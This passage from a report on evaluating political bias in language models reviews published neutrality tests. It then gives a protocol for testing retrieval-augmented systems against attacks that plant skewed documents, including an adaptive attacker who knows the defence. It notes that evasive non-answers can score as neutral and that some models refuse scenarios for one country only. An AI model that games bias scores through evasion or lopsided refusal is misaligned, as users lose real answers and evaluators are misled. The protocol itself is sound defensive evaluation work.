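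Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval is different from truth. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they haven't tested this. They also suggest choosing which sides to include by how many people hold each view. That rule suits disputes over values, but it would also include any factual error that enough people believed.

The deeper objection is that no neutral point exists. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate view is itself a political position and that saying nothing favours the stronger side. They recommend approximations of neutrality, all of which have drawbacks. Presenting all reasonable views, for example, can make weak ones look as credible as strong ones. Another approximation is avoidance. A model asked what share of the budget should go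 to schools might reply that schools serve students aged five to 18. A judge would probably label that reply neutral, so a stance score of zero would reward a system for not answering the question.

How balanced a model appears depends on the measure. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same task from opposing political sides, and a judge model compared the answers in each pair. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, which measures whether a model treats both sides alike, but only 46% of its answers acknowledged opposing views. Judge models also differed over evasive replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a second judge, sometimes passed pairs in which one answer looked neutral but hadn't engaged with the request.

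OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scored answers to about 500 prompts for five kinds of bias, including selective coverage of a single perspective. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero for bias. The test excludes web search and the choice of sources, which RAG attacks target, so a good result doesn't show that a system can resist planted documents.

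Stray and colleagues criticise such tests for relying on a single liberal-conservative axis and using no human ratings. They also call the tests proprietary and opaque, but that is only partly fair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and judge instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) has since used Anthropic's method and categories both to train models towards even-handedness and to test them. A test is a weaker check once developers train on it, so an evaluator of a RAG system should write some new questions.

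Two other studies found effects that a single score can conceal. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analysed legally equivalent conflicts between different countries. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario for one country only in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, which explained part of the gap in their results. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave eight models a political questionnaire in 300 configurations. Instruction wording, language and answer format each significantly affected a model's apparent political position. A RAG test should therefore use identical wording within each comparison and repeat the comparison with a few other wordings.

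### A test protocol

These steps combine the requirements above with those for budgets, labels and scores. The evaluator should plant documents only in a private copy of the corpus.

1. **Write down the pass rule.** Before the first run, name the goal, the margin and the width of the interval. For a defence against attacks, a sensible main measure is the residual skew, the difference between the attacked and clean scores with the defence on. Mark questions with settled answers at this stage.

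2. **Run every combination.** Test the clean and attacked corpora, each with the defence off and on, using both target stances and at least three budgets. With a second attack prepared for the defence, this makes 20 conditions:

| Corpus | Defence off | Defence on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 1 | 1 |
| Standard attack, two stances and three budgets | 6 | 6 |
| Attack prepared for the defence | – | 6 |

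3. **Repeat each condition.** Use one fixed version of the generator and judge, and alternate between conditions. Five repeats with 76 topics and five questions per topic come to 38,000 answers. At Claude Opus 4.8's median of 5.9 seconds each, that is about 62 hours of generation, or much less in parallel.

4. **Choose the deciding comparisons.** If a defence must pass at three budgets for two stances and has an 80% chance each time, its chance of passing all six could be as low as 26%. One solution is to let the largest budget decide, for both stances, and to treat the smaller ones as supporting evidence.

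5. **Publish results per question.** Give the label from every run, so that readers can recount the pro, neutral and con answers, look for topics that cancel out, and see which answers changed. List refusals separately.

6. **Measure answer quality.** Report each side's coverage, the validity of the arguments, and accuracy on settled questions, with and without an attack. Human ratings are useful mainly as averages. In Yang and colleagues' study, two people agreed on which of two answers was better for only 60% of pairs.

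7. **Let the attacker adapt.** Tell the attacker how the defence works, including any quota and classifier, and allow a fixed number of practice attempts on a separate set of questions. Keep the planting budget the same, and apply the pass rule to these results as well as to the standard attack.
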